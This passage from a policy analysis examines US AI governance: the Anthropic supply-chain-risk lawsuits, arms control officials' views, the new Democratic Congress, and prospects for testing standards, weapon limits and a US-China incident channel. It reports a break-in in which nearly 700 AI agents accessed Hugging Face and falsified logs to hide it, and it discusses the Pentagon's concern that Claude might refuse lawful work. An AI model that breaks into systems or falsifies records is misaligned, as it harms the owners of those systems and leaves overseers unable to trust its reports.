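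The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In August a federal court in California threw out one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse necessary work. It did not doubt the company's good intentions, but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on defence work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says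 Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials, including former Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman, supported the request and argued that Hegseth had made his decision first and found the reasons later. On 18 November, the administration opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later it was still pending, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

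This dispute differs from all nine earlier ones. A supplier asked for the limit, the Pentagon responded by cutting the supplier off, and the argument went to court, with no known role for the State Department. The dispute also shows why advocates might prefer a law to a contract. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons, so a company that accepts "all lawful uses" probably accepts those too. If Congress outlawed a particular use, the Pentagon could not get around the ban by changing suppliers.

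### DiNanno and Colby on arms control

Thomas DiNanno, State's under secretary for arms control, told senators in March that he sought "verifiable and enforceable" agreements. He said the New START treaty with Russia, which expired in February, had constrained only the United States, according to The Siasat Daily's *US faces twin nuclear threat*. Defense Daily's *Arms Control Head Says Continued Weapons Modernization Will Grab China’s ‘Attention’* reported that he also argued new American weapons, including 150 stealth bombers, would push China into talks.

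Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, similarly said at a deterrence conference in Omaha in August that the United States must pursue arms control while keeping a credible nuclear deterrent, according to Defense Daily's *Colby*. In the transcript, the Department of War's *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby* (2026), he calls nuclear modernisation "the single most important initiative for the American military". Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reported that Christopher Yeaw, one of DiNanno's assistant secretaries, told the same conference that nuclear testing and arms control reinforce each other.

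All three were discussing nuclear weapons, so their remarks are only indirect evidence about AI. But the remarks suggest that State's current leaders would not readily oppose the Pentagon. DiNanno's standard would also be hard for an AI agreement to meet, because a voluntary agreement is unenforceable and a binding one would be hard to verify. Colby may be more open to informal arrangements. Defense Daily reported that he thought arms control must evolve beyond treaties and that talks with China were still realistic.

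### Reasons the record should carry over

The military already has AI programmes and budgets to defend. A House committee's defence spending bill for 2027 gives priority to autonomous systems, and a Senate bill would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Hegseth is setting up his own Autonomous Warfare Command. Once these commands have staff and contracts, their officers will have much the same reason to resist limits as the Army and Marines had over landmines.

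AI policy is also as easy to reverse as landmine policy. Trump cancelled Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, and a later president could abandon the Shenzhen agreement or the company accord. A treaty would be harder to leave quietly, but it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

Like the diplomats, advocates of AI limits must argue from uncertain forecasts against generals who can describe a specific battle. The incidents of 2026 have helped their case a little. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. The break-in is concrete evidence that AI agents can escape control, though it does not show that a particular weapon would.

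### Reasons it may not

Nixon could end the biological weapons programme because his own government ran it. An order to the Pentagon would not stop a private company from training a dangerous model. Companies might support a limit that also bound their competitors, or fight one that cost them sales. Trump has said he is open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. For civilian AI, this economic objection could matter more than the Joint Chiefs' views.

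The military also has its own reasons to want safe AI. Commanders do not want a weapon that fails unpredictably or attacks their own troops, and the Pentagon's principles already require reliable systems. The secretary of defense could support a testing rule, as Laird supported ending the US biological weapons program. But in its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon regarded a model that might refuse its instructions as a security risk, while Anthropic saw some refusals as a safeguard. Both could support testing to prevent accidents and still disagree about whether the model should obey every lawful order.

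Verification is harder for AI than for most weapons. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a developer can copy a model quickly and train a dangerous one in an ordinary-looking data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concluded that governments could eventually check rules on large AI projects through several independent methods, including security features in chips and whistleblower programmes, but that many of the technologies still needed to be built or tested.

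Weak verification makes a strict treaty less likely, but American presidents still gave up biological weapons and nuclear tests, which they saw little use for. Presidents might see more use for AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) drew a similar lesson from the history of earlier weapons. They argued that a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible but that narrower agreements might work, depending partly on how useful a weapon was and how horrifying people found it.

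Some recent writing on China is about communication and acceptable uses of AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to talk regularly before something goes wrong, and Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, considers how they might build confidence. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), an American and a Chinese author discuss possible steps. Nuclear specialists are moving in the same direction. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, wants the next treaty with Russia to focus on inspections and information sharing instead of numerical limits. Sharing information should meet less military resistance than a ban, but it does less to restrain the countries involved.

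### The Democratic majorities from January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 255 of the 435 House seats and, counting allied independents, at least 55 of the 100 Senate seats. They had almost the same numbers in 1987, when Sam Nunn used the defence budget to restrain missile defence tests. Democrats can now hold hearings and refuse to approve money, but they would need 290 representatives and 67 senators to override a veto if everyone voted. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

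Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants more public testimony from senior officials and a review of contracts with private companies that could cover the Anthropic dispute. Chris Coons is the leading contender to chair the Foreign Relations Committee, where he could question DiNanno. Hearings might at least show whether State and the Pentagon disagree about AI.

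The new majorities will write the defence bills for 2028, and may also inherit unfinished bills for 2027. The 2028 process starts with a budget request due in February, around the time the Super Intelligence Force reports. Control of money gives the majorities real influence over an autonomous weapon but much less over frontier models, because companies can pay to train those models themselves. To restrict those companies, Congress would probably need a law that Trump would sign.

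### Who would have to agree

The conditions from the earlier cases give different answers for three requests that AI safety advocates might make.

| Request | Consent needed | Senate treaty vote |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding testing standard | The president and the companies; the Pentagon if the standard covers military systems | No |
| Limit on a planned weapon | The president and, in practice, the secretary of defense; or Congress through a law or funding restriction | Only for a treaty |
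| Incident notification with China | Trump and Xi, then the agencies and companies that would have to report | Not if Trump makes an executive agreement |

### A non-binding testing standard

If advocates wanted governments to agree on how companies should test frontier models before release, the secretary of defense would have little reason to object, because the agreement would not take away a weapon. An ally at State could collect endorsements from other governments, as with the 2023 declaration on military AI. The ally could also press China to adopt the same tests, which would help answer the complaint that safety rules burden only American companies.

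The White House is a bigger obstacle than the Pentagon. The administration refused to endorse even voluntary principles on military AI in February 2026, and Trump again opposed global AI rules in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A diplomat would probably do better to offer an American standard that other countries could copy. The auditors under the White House accord could apply that standard, but a company could still ignore an unwelcome result, and the ally at State could do little about that without help from Congress or the president.

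### A limit on a planned weapon

A proposal to require a person to approve every target before an autonomous drone attacks it would meet most of the conditions under which the diplomats lost. The Pentagon is planning a command for such weapons, and Hegseth has shown no interest in new limits. Trump could overrule him, but in the nine disputes no president adopted the diplomats' full position against the secretary of defense's wishes.

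A sympathetic official at State could try to get the Shenzhen agreement into writing, using Bessent's broader wording, and then argue that Trump had already promised China the human involvement that advocates wanted. Diplomats could also find out whether allied militaries would refuse to operate alongside weapons without it. But the Pentagon would help write the American negotiators' instructions and would probably prefer the narrower wording.

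Congress is a better place to start. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the military adopts AI, though neither has passed. Trump would find it harder to veto a funding restriction attached to a defence bill, because he wants the money in the rest of the bill. Advocates might have to accept an exemption for defences against incoming missiles, where waiting for a person to decide could be fatal.

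### An incident agreement with China

Incident notification has the best prospects of the three, because Trump and Xi have already agreed to a channel and the Pentagon would not have to give up a weapon. Most of the work is deciding what to report. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The Super Intelligence Force's review could recommend such rules for the United States.

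The two governments would then need a threshold for notification. Triolo suggested that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country might trigger one. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

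An ally at State could be especially useful here, because its diplomats know how to draft such definitions and in 1988 the department opened a centre to exchange arms control notifications with Moscow around the clock. Advocates would still need the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to agree on what to do when one of their own systems goes wrong, since a warning to Beijing could reveal a secret operation. Exempting military systems would make the agreement easier for them to accept. But the exemption could also exclude accidents involving nuclear command systems, and Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of such accidents should reach both countries' leaders quickly.
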